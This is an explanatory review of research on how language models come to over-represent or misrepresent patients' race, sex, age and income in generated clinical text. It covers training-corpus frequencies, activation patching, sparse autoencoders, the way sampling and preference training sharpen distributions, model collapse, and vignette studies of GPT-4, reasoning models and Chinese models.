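The association between two words can be measured by comparing how often they appear together with how often they would by chance. Suppose "nurse" is in 1% of passages and "she" is in 10%. By chance, both would appear in 0.1% of passages, so if both actually appear in 0.4%, they occur together four times as often as expected. Raw counts don't account for how common each word is. In The Pile, White terms outnumber those for every other race near all 15 of the diseases with government figures, so we can learn little about any one disease from that pattern.

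Yahia and colleagues found that a model's preferences had no relation to the corpus before training. From the 2,000th training step onwards, the model tended to favour the stereotyped wording of a sentence more when the corpus favoured it more. This correlation was significant on both test sets, and it grew over the same period in which the models learned to predict ordinary text. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, stereotyped preferences rose fastest in the first 7% of pretraining. Yahia and colleagues suggest that models acquire stereotypes through the same learning that makes them fluent, because both depend on which words go together.

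That is a plausible reading of a correlation, and the sentences are about general stereotypes rather than patients. The study also found variation that word counts cannot explain. Ten Pythia models trained on the same data, differing only in their random seeds (which set details such as the model's initial numbers), had similar overall scores, but their preference for stereotypes about physical appearance differed by as much as 19 percentage points. Mixing corpora had no simple effect either. On one test, models trained on each of two corpora alone chose the stereotyped sentence 61.0% and 61.9% of the time. A model trained on a one-to-three mix of the two chose it 63.5% of the time, above the range an average would fall in, though the 1.6-point gap could be partly chance.

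Yahia's result and the one in *Cross-Care* can be reconciled because they treat word frequency differently. After correcting for how common each word is, a corpus helps predict which way many of a model's associations lean. Ranking groups by raw counts mostly reflects which group words are common, and a model may rank the groups differently.

### Skews that run against the training notes

A model might also learn associations opposite to those in its training text. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) looked for such cases in ClinicalBERT, an older and much smaller kind of model that fills in a missing word instead of continuing a text. Its developers trained it on notes from one Boston hospital. Soetan took 98 sentences from those notes, such as "The [...] patient became [...] when attempts were made to reposition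 them", inserted one of eight combinations of race and sex, and recorded the probability the model assigned to words such as "agitated", "refused" and "agreed". White men were the comparison group.

Soetan then checked each significant difference against the notes. If, for example, a word was more common in notes on Black patients than in notes on White patients, and the model also assigned it a higher probability for a Black patient, the difference reflected the notes. If the model assigned it a lower probability, the difference contradicted them. Of 32 significant differences, 11 reflected the notes and 21 contradicted them. The proportion that contradicted the notes was highest for Black patients, at 12 of 15, and lowest for Asian patients, at 3 of 9.

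The model's word probabilities did not always match the word frequencies in the notes. "Refused" was about twice as common in notes on Black patients as in notes on White patients (15.4 against 7.8 per 10,000 words), yet the model gave it a lower probability for a Black woman than for a White man. The model also gave "requested" and "agreed" lower probabilities for Black patients of both sexes, although both words were at least as common in notes on Black patients as in notes on White patients. Soetan concludes that most of the bias comes from the model.

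The evidence doesn't support such a firm conclusion. The published rates for Asian patients are all multiples of 4.76 and those for Hispanic patients are multiples of 4.17, which suggests between zero and about ten occurrences each. One extra note could reverse some of the comparisons. The paper also lists only 17 significant results individually and does not explain the total of 32.

A deeper problem is that Soetan sorted the notes by the race in the patient's hospital record, while ClinicalBERT learned only from the text of the notes. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, found that only 4.3% of the discharge summaries they sampled from the same database state the patient's race. In the others, the model had no direct way to connect "refused" with the word "Black". If the few notes that state race use different language from the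 rest, a model could accurately reflect its training text and still contradict Soetan's counts. A fairer comparison would count the words that appear near a stated race.

A study outside medicine points to the same conclusion as Soetan's, with stronger evidence. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) examined systems that translate speech into languages with grammatical gender. None of them closely matched the gender each term most often had in the training data. They seem instead to have learned the data's general excess of masculine forms. A clinical model could likewise learn a broad tendency, such as treating patients as male by default, and apply it to diseases where its training text doesn't support it.

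### Changing a patient's sex inside the model

Comparing a model's inputs with its outputs doesn't show how the model gets from one to the other. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer every token has an activation, a long list of numbers that later layers use. Researchers use activation patching to find out which of these numbers carry a particular piece of information. They copy an activation from one run of the model into another and see whether the output changes.

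Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, applied the method to OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open model that made 94% of its invented patients with multiple sclerosis female. In American studies the real share is about 76%. The procedure has four steps:

1. Have the model write a vignette about a patient with multiple sclerosis, and record the probability $p$ that it gives "Male" as the patient's sex.
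2. Run the model on the sentence "The patient is Male" and save the activation of the word "Male" at one layer.
3. Run the vignette prompt again, but at the same layer replace the activation of one token with the saved one.
4. Record the new probability $p_*$ of "Male", and repeat for every combination of token and layer.

The rewrite score then expresses the change as a fraction of the largest increase possible:

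$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_* - p}{1 - p}$$

If patching raises the probability of "Male" from 0.06 to 0.53, the score is 0.47 / 0.94, or 0.5. A score of 1 means the patch made "Male" certain, and 0 means the patch left its probability unchanged.

High scores were concentrated in the 18th layer, at the last fragment of the disease's name. So once the model has processed "multiple sclerosis", its activations at that point already carry information about the sex of the patient it will describe. Copying the "Male" activation there at normal strength did not change the patient's sex, but at double strength every vignette was about a man. The rest of the case stayed largely the same, and the text was no less fluent.

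Ahsan and colleagues got the same result without the word "Male" by copying the activation of "prostate" from a prompt about prostate cancer. They patched it into sentences about jobs, such as "The nurse was fired because", which the model had been continuing with "she". The model switched to a male pronoun in 25 of 26 cases. Its association between prostate cancer and being male is therefore part of a general representation of sex that it also uses outside medicine.

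Information about race was harder to locate than information about sex. The experiments used sarcoidosis, for which the model mostly generated Black patients, and hepatitis B, for which it mostly generated Asian patients. Patching an early layer or one of several middle layers had some effect, but patching any single layer changed the patient's race much less reliably than it had changed the patient's sex. Patching several neighbouring layers at once worked better, which suggests that information about race is spread across more layers.

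The team next tested whether these activations affect a clinical judgement. They collected 1,000 hospital summaries of women that mentioned anxiety but not depression, and asked the model whether each patient was at risk of depression. To compare the sexes, they replaced words such as "she" and "Mrs." with "patient" and then patched in either the "Male" or the "Female" activation. The model answered yes 3.5 percentage points more often with the "Female" activation than with the "Male" one. For race, it answered yes 8.25 points more often with the "Black" activation than with the "White" one, though that gap varied widely across four wordings of the question (±5.8 points).

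Since the summaries were otherwise identical, the altered activations caused these differences. It is unclear whether the differences are errors, because doctors do diagnose depression more often in women, and a model might reasonably allow for that when a summary is inconclusive. A patch at double strength also may not reflect normal use. When the team instead stated the patient's identity in the prompt, the gap was 3.6 points for sex, almost the same as with patching, but only 4.3 points for race, so the patch may exaggerate the effect of race. The team tested only one small model, and *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models* (2026) notes that such research on medical tasks is still scarce.

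### What else activates a model's representation of race

Patching requires researchers to pick a word such as "Male" in advance. A sparse autoencoder, the "SAE" in the title of Ahsan and Wallace's paper, lets them search without choosing a word first. It is a second, smaller network that breaks each activation into a few active features out of thousands of possible ones. Researchers then read the passages that activate a feature most strongly to work out what it represents.

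Ahsan and Wallace ran two versions of Google's Gemma 2 on discharge summaries and looked for the features that best predicted whether a patient was Black or White. In both versions, the best predictor was a feature that responded to phrases such as "African American". It also responded to conditions more common among Black Americans, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy, and to mentions of cocaine, gunshot wounds and prison.

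They then strengthened the feature while the models read 500 summaries of hospital stays and judged whether each patient might become belligerent. The share of yes answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 points in the larger one. Strengthening a feature for White patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 points in the larger one. The models gave the patient's race when prompted for it, but none of their explanations mentioned race as a reason.

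Those increases show that the association exists, but they don't estimate how much a patient's race matters in ordinary use. Ahsan and Wallace chose how far to strengthen the feature by favouring settings that produced many yes answers without garbling the text. The contrast with the White feature is more informative than the size of either number.

Switching off race-related features had a much larger effect on a simple task than on realistic ones. When the smaller model invented patients with cocaine abuse, switching the feature off reduced the share who were Black from 88% to 46%. When the models answered questions about real hospital summaries and detailed pain cases, switching off all the race-related features that Ahsan and Wallace could find moved the balance between yes and no by less than 3%. They suggest that race is more spread out and mixed with clinical concepts in longer, more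 complex cases. The tool may also miss part of what the model represents. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025), the effects found with the sparse autoencoders available for Llama models were too weak for a reliable test of this type.

### What frequency leaves unexplained

Word counts help predict how well a model has learned a term and, once researchers correct for common words, the direction of many of its stereotypes. They are poor predictors of which group a model will rank first for a disease, and they cannot explain why models trained on the same text differ. Three other influences probably explain some of what word counts do not.

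Through indirect association, a model can link a group to a disease because of something they have in common, even if the two rarely appear together. Hansen and colleagues give the example of a chain from race to poverty to illness, which might explain why GPT-4 invented so many Hispanic patients with tuberculosis. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (Hu, Li and Gao, 2026) examined the internal responses of three open models to clinical notes that imply a patient's race without stating it, for instance by mentioning an interpreter or a country of origin. In all three, indirect references to White patients corresponded to words such as "Russian" and "Moscow", and those to Black patients to words such as "Haiti" and "Caribbean". A count of the words "White" and "Black" would miss these associations. "Moscow" probably appears because doctors seldom record the language or birthplace of White patients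 born in America.

Ambiguous words also influence these associations, and they may confuse the model as well as the researchers counting them. Hu and colleagues found individual units in Qwen2.5 and Mistral that correspond both to "Black" and to words for the colour, including the Chinese word and, in Mistral, "dark". A model can usually use context to tell the meanings apart, and a shared unit doesn't prove that it mixes them up. But text about colour could still affect what the model associates with people through these shared units. Reversing the units most closely tied to race changed some of the models' biased predictions but left much of the bias in place, so no small set of units accounts for all of it.

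The remaining influence is post-training. Yahia and colleagues found that it largely preserves both the correlation with the corpus and the parts of the model that produce stereotyped preferences, with small shifts that vary by model and type of stereotype. *Cross-Care* reports more mixed results for diseases. For the largest Llama 2 model, training on example answers or on preferences between pairs of answers barely changed the ranking of racial groups, but the official chat version, trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, ranked them noticeably differently. All the post-trained versions leaned more towards women and less towards Black patients in English than the original, and none came closer to real disease rates.

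Post-training can change a model's answers more than it changes the associations behind them. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) compared models' internal estimates of a user's expertise with the reading level of the answers they wrote. It concluded that testing only a model's output underestimates the demographic associations the model has learned.

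## Why generated text can be more skewed than its sources

A model that has learned the right proportions can still exaggerate them in the text it writes. Post-training changes the model's probabilities, and the software that picks each word can change them again. Either step can sharpen the output distribution, making the most common answers even more common.

Suppose that 66% of people with rheumatoid arthritis, an inflammatory joint disease, are women. Estimates differ, and a systematic review, *Sex bias consideration in healthcare machine-learning research*, gives a worldwide figure of about 70%. In *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) found that 97% of the rheumatoid arthritis patients GPT-4 invented were women.

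### Temperature

Before picking the next word, the software raises each word's probability $p_i$ to the power $1/T$, where $T$ is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A sampling temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 squares them, which shrinks a small probability proportionally more than a large one, and then rescales them to sum to 1. If the model gives "woman" a probability of 0.66 and "man" 0.34, the squares are 0.436 and 0.116, and the share of women rises to 0.436 / 0.552, or 79%.

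| Temperature | Power | Women among generated patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 58% |
| 1 | 1 | 66% |
| 0.7 | 1.43 | 72% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 79% |
| 0.19 | 5.2 | 97% |

With only two options, the power acts directly on the odds. The odds of a woman are 0.66 / 0.34, or 1.94 to one, and raising 1.94 to the power 5.2 gives about 31 to one, which is 97%. To find the power that turns one share into another, divide the logarithms of the two odds:

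$$\gamma = \frac{\ln(0.97/0.03)}{\ln(0.66/0.34)} \approx 5.2$$

Temperature alone cannot explain GPT-4's 97%. Zack and colleagues used a setting of 0.7, which would raise 66% to only 72%, and other settings between 0 and 1 made little difference to their results. GPT-4's probabilities must already have been lopsided before the software applied the temperature.

Temperature acts on every word, so lowering it reduces unusual combinations the most. If 10% of arthritis patients are young, and age and sex are unrelated, young men make up 3.4% of patients. A temperature of 0.5 reduces the share of men from 34% to 21% and the share of young patients from 10% to 1.2%, so only about 0.3% of the generated patients are young men. The combination almost disappears even though each characteristic looks moderately skewed on its own.

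### How preference training raises the power

Post-training can have the same effect as a low temperature, even when nobody involved prefers one sex to the other. In a common form of post-training, a second model learns from raters' choices to give any answer a score, called a reward. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher rewards, with a penalty for drifting far from the original model.

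Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace the sharpening to what they call typicality bias, a tendency of raters to favour familiar, predictable text. They point to psychological research showing that people tend to like things more after seeing them often, and to judge easily read text as more truthful. To express this mathematically, they divide the reward for an answer $y$ to a given prompt into its real quality and a bonus for familiarity:

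$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the probability that the original model gives the answer, which serves as a measure of how typical the text is. The number $\alpha$ is the strength of the raters' preference for typical text. Training looks for new probabilities $\pi(y)$ that make the average reward, minus the penalty, as large as possible:

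$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm's average over all answers is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the new model matches the original and grows as the two models become more different.

At the best possible set of probabilities, shifting a little probability from one answer to another cannot raise the total. That requires the expression in square brackets to have the same value for every answer. Solving for $\pi$ gives

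$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where the symbol $\propto$ means that the results still need rescaling to add up to one. Now put the two-part reward into this formula. The familiarity bonus becomes $\exp(\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) / \beta)$, which is the same as $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\alpha/\beta}$, so

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

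The ideal trained model, which researchers call the optimal policy, is therefore the original distribution raised to a power above one and multiplied by a term for quality. The power is higher when the preference for familiar text is stronger or the penalty is weaker.

For a teaching case about arthritis, a female patient and a male patient may be equally good answers. The quality term then cancels out, leaving only the power. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, the power is 2 and the share of women rises from 66% to 79%. The share reaches 97% when $\alpha$ is about 4.2 times as large as $\beta$. A rater who compares two vignettes at a time would have no way to notice the skew, because each vignette could be an excellent case.

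The calculation illustrates the mechanism but does not measure GPT-4. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what share of women the original model would have produced. If it produced the worldwide figure of 70%, a power of 4.1 would be enough. If the training text had already led it to 80%, a power of 2.5 would be enough. The calculation also assumes that the model's whole answer is the patient's sex. Across complete vignettes, the result depends on how varied the cases about each sex are, because the power favours individual texts that were likely under the original model.

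### How much raters favour familiar text

*Verbalized Sampling* tests for the bias using a public collection of answers that people had rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. Across 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the answer rated more helpful was usually also the one to which a model without post-training assigned a higher probability. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 when that model was Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 when it was GLM 4.5. An answer one standard deviation more typical had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating.

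A broader check tested five models without post-training on four preference datasets. The models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in 51.6% to 61.7% of cases, always above the 50% expected by chance. One of the datasets contains GPT-4's judgements instead of people's, so replacing human raters with a model does not obviously remove the preference for more probable text.

These results are better evidence that the bias exists than of how large it is. Raters may have preferred the more typical of two equally correct answers because it was clearer or more complete. The estimates of $\alpha$ also use the average log-probability per token, whereas the derivation uses the total for the whole answer. In a vignette of 100 tokens, the choice between "woman" and "man" barely changes the average. If raters respond to the average, $\beta$ would have to be 100 times smaller to produce the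 same power. The published values of $\alpha$ therefore cannot go directly into the formula, and typicality bias may skew the patient's sex less in a long case than in a one-line answer.

Other parts of post-training can narrow the output even without a preference for familiar text. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that reward-based training encourages a model to give high-scoring answers with high probability, whereas pretraining encourages it to match the frequencies in its training text. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses training that marks each answer as either right or wrong. In theory, the ideal result keeps the original proportions among the right answers, so 66% of valid arthritis cases would still be about women. But a real model usually cannot match that ideal exactly. When the penalty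 for departing from the original model is weak, even a slight gain in the share of right answers outweighs a large loss of variety, and training can push the model towards repeating a few safe answers. This prediction is qualitative and does not include an estimate of how large the effect would be for patients.

### Describing a distribution without sampling from it

A model that always gives the same answer may still have learned the full range of answers. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, showed this with models post-trained to follow instructions. In one test they told GPT-4o to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%, giving one answer per call. In 200 calls at a temperature of 1, it answered A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B every time. A model that treated requests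 for an arthritis patient in the same way would write only about women.

Jang and colleagues measured the error as total variation distance, the fraction of answers that would have to change for the results to match the target. A 100/0 split for a 70/30 target gives an error of 0.30. GPT-4o's average error was 0.52 over five tasks, including a fair coin and an even choice among five numbers. When they instead asked the model to state the probabilities in a single call, the error fell to 0.03.

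Better instructions hardly helped: the team tried telling the model how skewed its earlier answers had been, naming the problem, and having it draw a random number before answering, but the average error never fell below 0.43. The numbers it drew were far from random. When asked for a whole number between 1 and 100, GPT-4o chose 42 in 78% of calls, and when told not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52%.

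Raising the temperature could not fix the skew either. In the 70/30 task, the model gave A roughly 2.5 million times the probability of B. Flattening that ratio to 70/30 would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI allows at most 2.

To find out where the problem comes from, Jang and colleagues compared smaller open models before and after post-training on five similar tasks.

| Model | Average error before post-training | Average error after |
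|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.24 | 0.44 |

Post-training increased the error in all four models, though the original models had errors too. For OLMo 2, whose developers released a copy after every stage, the error rose to 0.32 after training on example answers, 0.41 after training on preferences and 0.44 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Additional pretraining on code did not increase the error in Qwen2.5, which suggests that the cause is training to follow instructions rather than additional training in general.

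The original and post-trained models received differently formatted prompts, so the team also ran a test with the prompt held fixed. They added the post-training changes to the original model's internal numbers in increasing fractions. The error grew as the fraction increased, from 0.20 to 0.46 in Qwen2.5.

Preference training cannot be the only cause, because the error rose in OLMo 2 before that stage began. It also rose in Mistral, whose public description includes training on example answers but not reinforcement learning from human feedback. The derivation from typicality bias therefore explains only one of several causes.

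The contrast between 0.52 and 0.03 overstates what the model had learned, because the prompts gave the target percentages and a correct description only had to repeat them. In a more informative test, the team had GPT-4o answer 100 questions from American polls as 100 invented respondents, each with a stated race, sex, age, education, income and party. The pooled answers had an average error of 0.46 against the real results. When the team instead asked for the distribution of public opinion in a single request, with no invented respondents, the error was 0.22. The model had therefore learned something about how opinions vary that did not show up in its answers as individual respondents. In a smaller test, 57 of 100 combinations of respondent and question produced the same answer in all 50 repeated calls.

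According to Zhang and colleagues, the gap arises because the most likely answer depends on the kind of request. The most likely single arthritis patient is a woman, but the most likely list of 20 may include several men, because lists in the training text tend to be varied. Their method, verbalized sampling, prompts the model for several answers and their probabilities. It produced poems, stories and jokes that were 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from ordinary prompts.

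The distribution a model describes can still be wrong. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked nine open models for probabilities over choices such as which airport a traveller would fly to. Each model's favourites soon stabilised when the team repeated the question, but they differed greatly between models. Consistent figures from one model are therefore weak evidence that they are right, and a model asked for the share of women with arthritis could consistently repeat a skew from its training text.

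### When models train on generated text

Generated text can become training data for later models, which compounds the sharpening. Suppose that each model squares the proportions it has learned, rescales them to total 100%, and produces the next model's only training text. If 66% of the arthritis patients in the original human-written text are women, the share rises to 79% in the first model's output, 93% in the second's and 99.5% in the third's. If humans instead always write half of the training text, with the same 66% share, the models' output levels off at about 94% women. Men then still appear in the generated text, but they make up a smaller share than among real patients.

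Rare groups can also disappear by chance, even without sharpening. If a group makes up 1% of patients and a model learns from 100 generated cases, there is a 37% chance that none of them includes a member of the group. The model then has no examples of the group, and neither does any later model trained only on its output. Larger datasets make this less likely for any one group, but some diseases and combinations of characteristics will still be rare enough to be missed.

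He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested the process on medical records in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*. They trained a model on real records, had it generate new ones, and trained the next model only on those, continuing for four generations. Each generation started from the same pretrained model, so the losses came from the text rather than accumulated training. They ran the experiment with GPT-2, which is small and very old, and with the larger Qwen3-8B.

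In radiology reports, the vocabulary shrank from 12,078 different words to about 200. By the fourth generation, masses, nodules and fractures had disappeared from the sampled reports, which mostly mentioned a few common diagnoses such as pneumonia. The generated patients also skewed heavily towards middle-aged men. With Qwen3-8B and eye clinic notes, the vocabulary grew from 11,195 words to 37,456, but much of the growth was irrelevant text, and terms for distinguishing types of glaucoma became 78.5% less common. Checking only vocabulary size would have given the false impression that the notes were becoming more varied.

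Generating more text did not prevent the decline, but mixing in real records and filtering the generated ones for quality preserved variety. The main experiment may therefore overstate the danger, because it removed all human text after the first generation, which hospitals are unlikely to do. A visit note drafted from a recording also describes an actual patient, so the model does not have to invent the patient's sex. Such notes seem more likely to lose rare findings than to change who the patients are. Even so, when He and colleagues gave later generations of the model details of a particular patient, the discharge instructions it wrote had almost no overlap with those details.

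Mathematical work explains why retaining human text helps. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier results for a simple model that fits a bell curve to some data, draws new data from the curve, and repeats. The variance (a measure of spread) eventually shrinks to zero if each new batch replaces the old data. If the original data and all later batches are kept, the expected variance levels off, at about 98% of its original value with 100 points per batch.

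Filtering can undo that protection. Qiao and colleagues prove that if each round keeps only the generated points closest to a fixed ideal, the variance again shrinks to zero, even when all the earlier data are retained. They are considering institutions, such as hospitals, that cannot pool their records and so judge generated data against their own. A hospital with few young arthritis patients might discard realistic cases about young people because they look unusual there. The proof assumes that the data follow bell curves and that there is a single ideal point, so it identifies a risk but does not predict how fast a real hospital's data would narrow.

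### Skews that sharpening cannot explain

Sharpening the proportions of two groups, by raising them to a power above one and rescaling, always increases the larger group's share, so sharpening alone cannot explain why a model over-represents the smaller group or turns it into the majority. In *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms*, 88% of the patients with hypertension that GPT-4 generated were men, compared with about 49% of real patients with hypertension. Sharpening the real proportions would have produced slightly too many women.

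An earlier skew in the source text could provide the missing part of the explanation. If the model had learned from its sources that 60% of hypertension patients were men, sharpening with a power of 4.9 would raise that to 88%. Selection in the medical literature would then determine the direction of the error, and sharpening would determine its size. Nobody has measured either number for GPT-4, so this is only a possible explanation.

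With three or more groups, the second largest can also grow. For example, squaring shares of 45%, 40% and 15% and rescaling them to total 100% gives about 53%, 42% and 6%. If a group other than the largest is over-represented, there isn't necessarily another cause, but this effect can only shrink the smallest group's share.

The quality term in the formula can push in the opposite direction, which may be why the models that Zheng and colleagues tested made most of their invented chief executives women. If the original models had matched women's real share of such posts, 33%, a power of 2 would have cut that share to 20%. But if raters reward stories about female executives even slightly more, a weak penalty magnifies the difference. With no typicality bias, a reward advantage of 1.9 times $\beta$ would raise 33% to 77%, the lowest share that any of those models produced. Post-training meant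 to counter stereotypes could overshoot in this way.

Some models produce too much variety rather than too little. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also covers models that spread their answers too widely, which corresponds to a power below one. Such a model would make too many of its arthritis patients men.

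## Which patients models invent

A teacher might ask a language model for a case about sarcoidosis, a disease that forms clumps of inflamed tissue in the lungs and other organs, without specifying the patient's age, sex or race. The model fills in those details, and researchers can count how often each one appears across many cases.

### The GPT-4 study that set the method

Zack and colleagues developed the procedure in 2023, and later studies have copied it. They chose 18 conditions. Some, such as COVID-19, affect all groups about equally. Others have known biological links to sex or ancestry, and a few, such as tuberculosis, have real or supposed links to poverty or place of origin. For each condition, they ran ten prompts 100 times each to generate 1,000 patients, enough to detect a gap of about 7 percentage points. They then compared the patients' race and sex with US figures from published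 research.

*Coding Inequity*, the preprint of the study by Zack, Lehman and colleagues, lists the ten prompts. All of them request demographic details, and several sound like a busy teacher asking for help with a lesson. One asks for "a typical patient", so the most common kind of patient is a reasonable answer to it every time. The other nine don't ask for a typical patient, though a model may respond to them in much the same way.

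The racial mix of the patients GPT-4 invented differed significantly from that of real patients for all 18 conditions, and the mix of men and women differed for all but prostate cancer and pre-eclampsia. Of 1,000 invented sarcoidosis patients, 966 were Black, 835 were women and 810 were Black women. Black people and women have a higher risk of the disease, but not nearly enough to explain those numbers. Women made up 96% of the multiple sclerosis patients whose sex GPT-4 stated. For conditions that affect the sexes about equally, such as colon cancer, it wrote mostly about men. It generally invented too few Hispanic and Asian patients, but too many for tuberculosis and hepatitis B.

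Zack and colleagues also added the phrase "I am a medical educator in" followed by a country to the prompt. Naming the United States barely changed the results, so GPT-4's default patient was apparently American. Naming Canada or Norway produced more White patients for most diseases, although the team describes Canada's population as more diverse than the US population. The exceptions were sarcoidosis and hepatitis B. Too many of the sarcoidosis patients were Black and too many of the hepatitis B patients were Asian, whichever country the prompt named.

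GPT-4 is long obsolete, but the study exposed a problem with how people check generated cases. Emily Alsentzer, its corresponding author, said in a press release from Brigham and Women's Hospital that clinicians find systemic biases very hard to detect when they view one case at a time. Yet most checking is done that way. *Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large Language Models in Health Professions Education* (Zouakia, Szymczak and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 72 studies of AI-written teaching material. Most of the studies relied on experts, usually in small panels, to judge the cases, and only five analysed bias statistically.

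### Reasoning models

*Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, by Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), repeats the experiment with o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two models that generate a chain of reasoning before answering. The team used the same 18 conditions, specified American patients, and generated 36,000 vignettes.

Docking and colleagues defined misrepresentation as a group's share of the invented patients minus its share of real patients. If 60% of a model's HIV patients were Black, compared with 40% in American studies of HIV, the misrepresentation would be +20 points. With 1,000 vignettes per model for each condition, even a small gap can be statistically significant, so they counted only gaps above 20 points as large enough to matter in practice. The table gives the median across the 18 conditions in percentage points, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

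| Group | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +44 (−12 to +75) | +31 (−21 to +81) |
| White | −8.2 (−56 to +33) | −21 (−63 to +41) |
| Hispanic | −14 (−27 to +0.7) | −8.8 (−26 to +53) |
| Asian | −4.6 (−37 to 0) | −4.4 (−35 to +47) |
| Women | −27 (−47 to +31) | −23 (−47 to +33) |

The share of at least one racial group was off by more than 20 points in 14 conditions for o3-mini, 16 for DeepSeek-R1 and 12 for GPT-4. For sex, the counts were 10, 12 and 12, respectively. The two newer models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, tended to exaggerate the share of whichever sex is more common among real patients, as sharpening would predict.

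The ranges also show that stereotypes differ between models. Unlike GPT-4, o3-mini did not over-represent Asian patients in any condition, and it never over-represented Hispanic patients by as much as one point. DeepSeek-R1 over-represented Asian patients by up to 47 points and Hispanic patients by up to 53.

The 20-point threshold can miss the complete omission of a small group. If a group makes up 6% of the people with a disease, a model that leaves it out of every case produces a gap of only 6 points. The median shortfall for Asian patients, 4.6 points, is small compared with the figure for Black patients, but it would remove about three quarters of a group that size. Checking for such omissions requires the ratio of a group's share of the generated cases to its share of real patients, as well as the difference between them.

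Docking and colleagues read the reasoning behind 20 of DeepSeek-R1's vignettes. It used phrases such as "more prevalent in" to justify a choice of race or sex, but cited no figures. They suggest that reasoning may amplify stereotypes by stating them explicitly. The experiment cannot establish this, because GPT-4 differs from the newer models in much more than the lack of a reasoning step. A proper test would run one model with reasoning switched on and off. The results do rule out the idea that reasoning before answering will correct the skew by itself.

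### British patients with no stated disease

In *Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts*, Veenhuizen and O'Malley (2025) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini each play 250 patients in the United Kingdom. They did not specify a disease, and they deliberately gave no instructions about age, sex or ethnicity. They then compared the simulated patients with the 2021 census of England and Wales.

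Neither model invented a patient under 25. The oldest patient was 47 for GPT-3.5 and 56 for GPT-4o mini, and 71% of GPT-4o mini's patients were between 45 and 49. Both models therefore left out people under 25 or over 59, who make up more than half of the real population and include nearly everyone a pediatrician or geriatrician would treat. Men made up 65% of GPT-3.5's patients and 93% of GPT-4o mini's, compared with 49% in the census.

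The names show how little the cases varied. GPT-4o mini used nine combinations of first name and surname for 250 patients and named 186 of them John. Percentages add little here, because the model was writing nearly the same patient repeatedly.

The ethnicity result is weaker. Veenhuizen and O'Malley used software that estimates ethnicity from names, based on how people with each name described themselves in the 2011 census. It classed 74.4% of GPT-3.5's patients as White British, exactly the census share, and none as Black or Asian. But many Black Britons have names such as John Smith, so the software will tend to miss them. GPT-4o mini produced too few different names for the software to give any estimate.

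### Income, education and insurance in China

Most of this research covers only race and sex. Liu and colleagues also covered income, education and health insurance, comparing 8,289 usable cases from three Chinese models with national surveys.

| Group | Real share | Qwen | Ernie | Baichuan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension, low education | 79.5% | 17.8% | 90.9% | 33.3% |
| Hypertension, low income | 78.5% | 43.9% | 94.8% | 73.6% |
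| Diabetes, low education | 45.5% | 14.9% | 84.1% | 27.0% |
| Diabetes, low income | 43.2% | 13.2% | 61.1% | 23.1% |
| Diabetes, ethnic minority | 7.5% | 20.2% | 2.1% | 0% |

According to the abstract, the models consistently over-represented people with high incomes and good education. Qwen and Baichuan did, but Ernie under-represented them for hypertension and diabetes. Hepatitis B was the only disease for which all three models invented too many highly educated patients: 92.4% for Qwen, 85.2% for Baichuan and 38.4% for Ernie, compared with a real share of 22.2%.

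Pooling the models' results can hide errors completely. The three figures for ethnic minorities with diabetes average 7.4%, almost exactly the real 7.5%, although Qwen's was nearly three times the real figure and Baichuan's was zero. Liu and colleagues report no significant bias by ethnicity for diabetes in their combined results. A teacher uses one model at a time, so the separate columns are more useful than the average.

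Among real hypertension patients, 0.5% had no insurance, compared with 4.6% of the patients Ernie invented. The gap is about four percentage points, but it made uninsured patients about nine times as common in Ernie's text as in reality. There were no national figures on insurance for the other two diseases, so nobody could score the models on insurance for those diseases.

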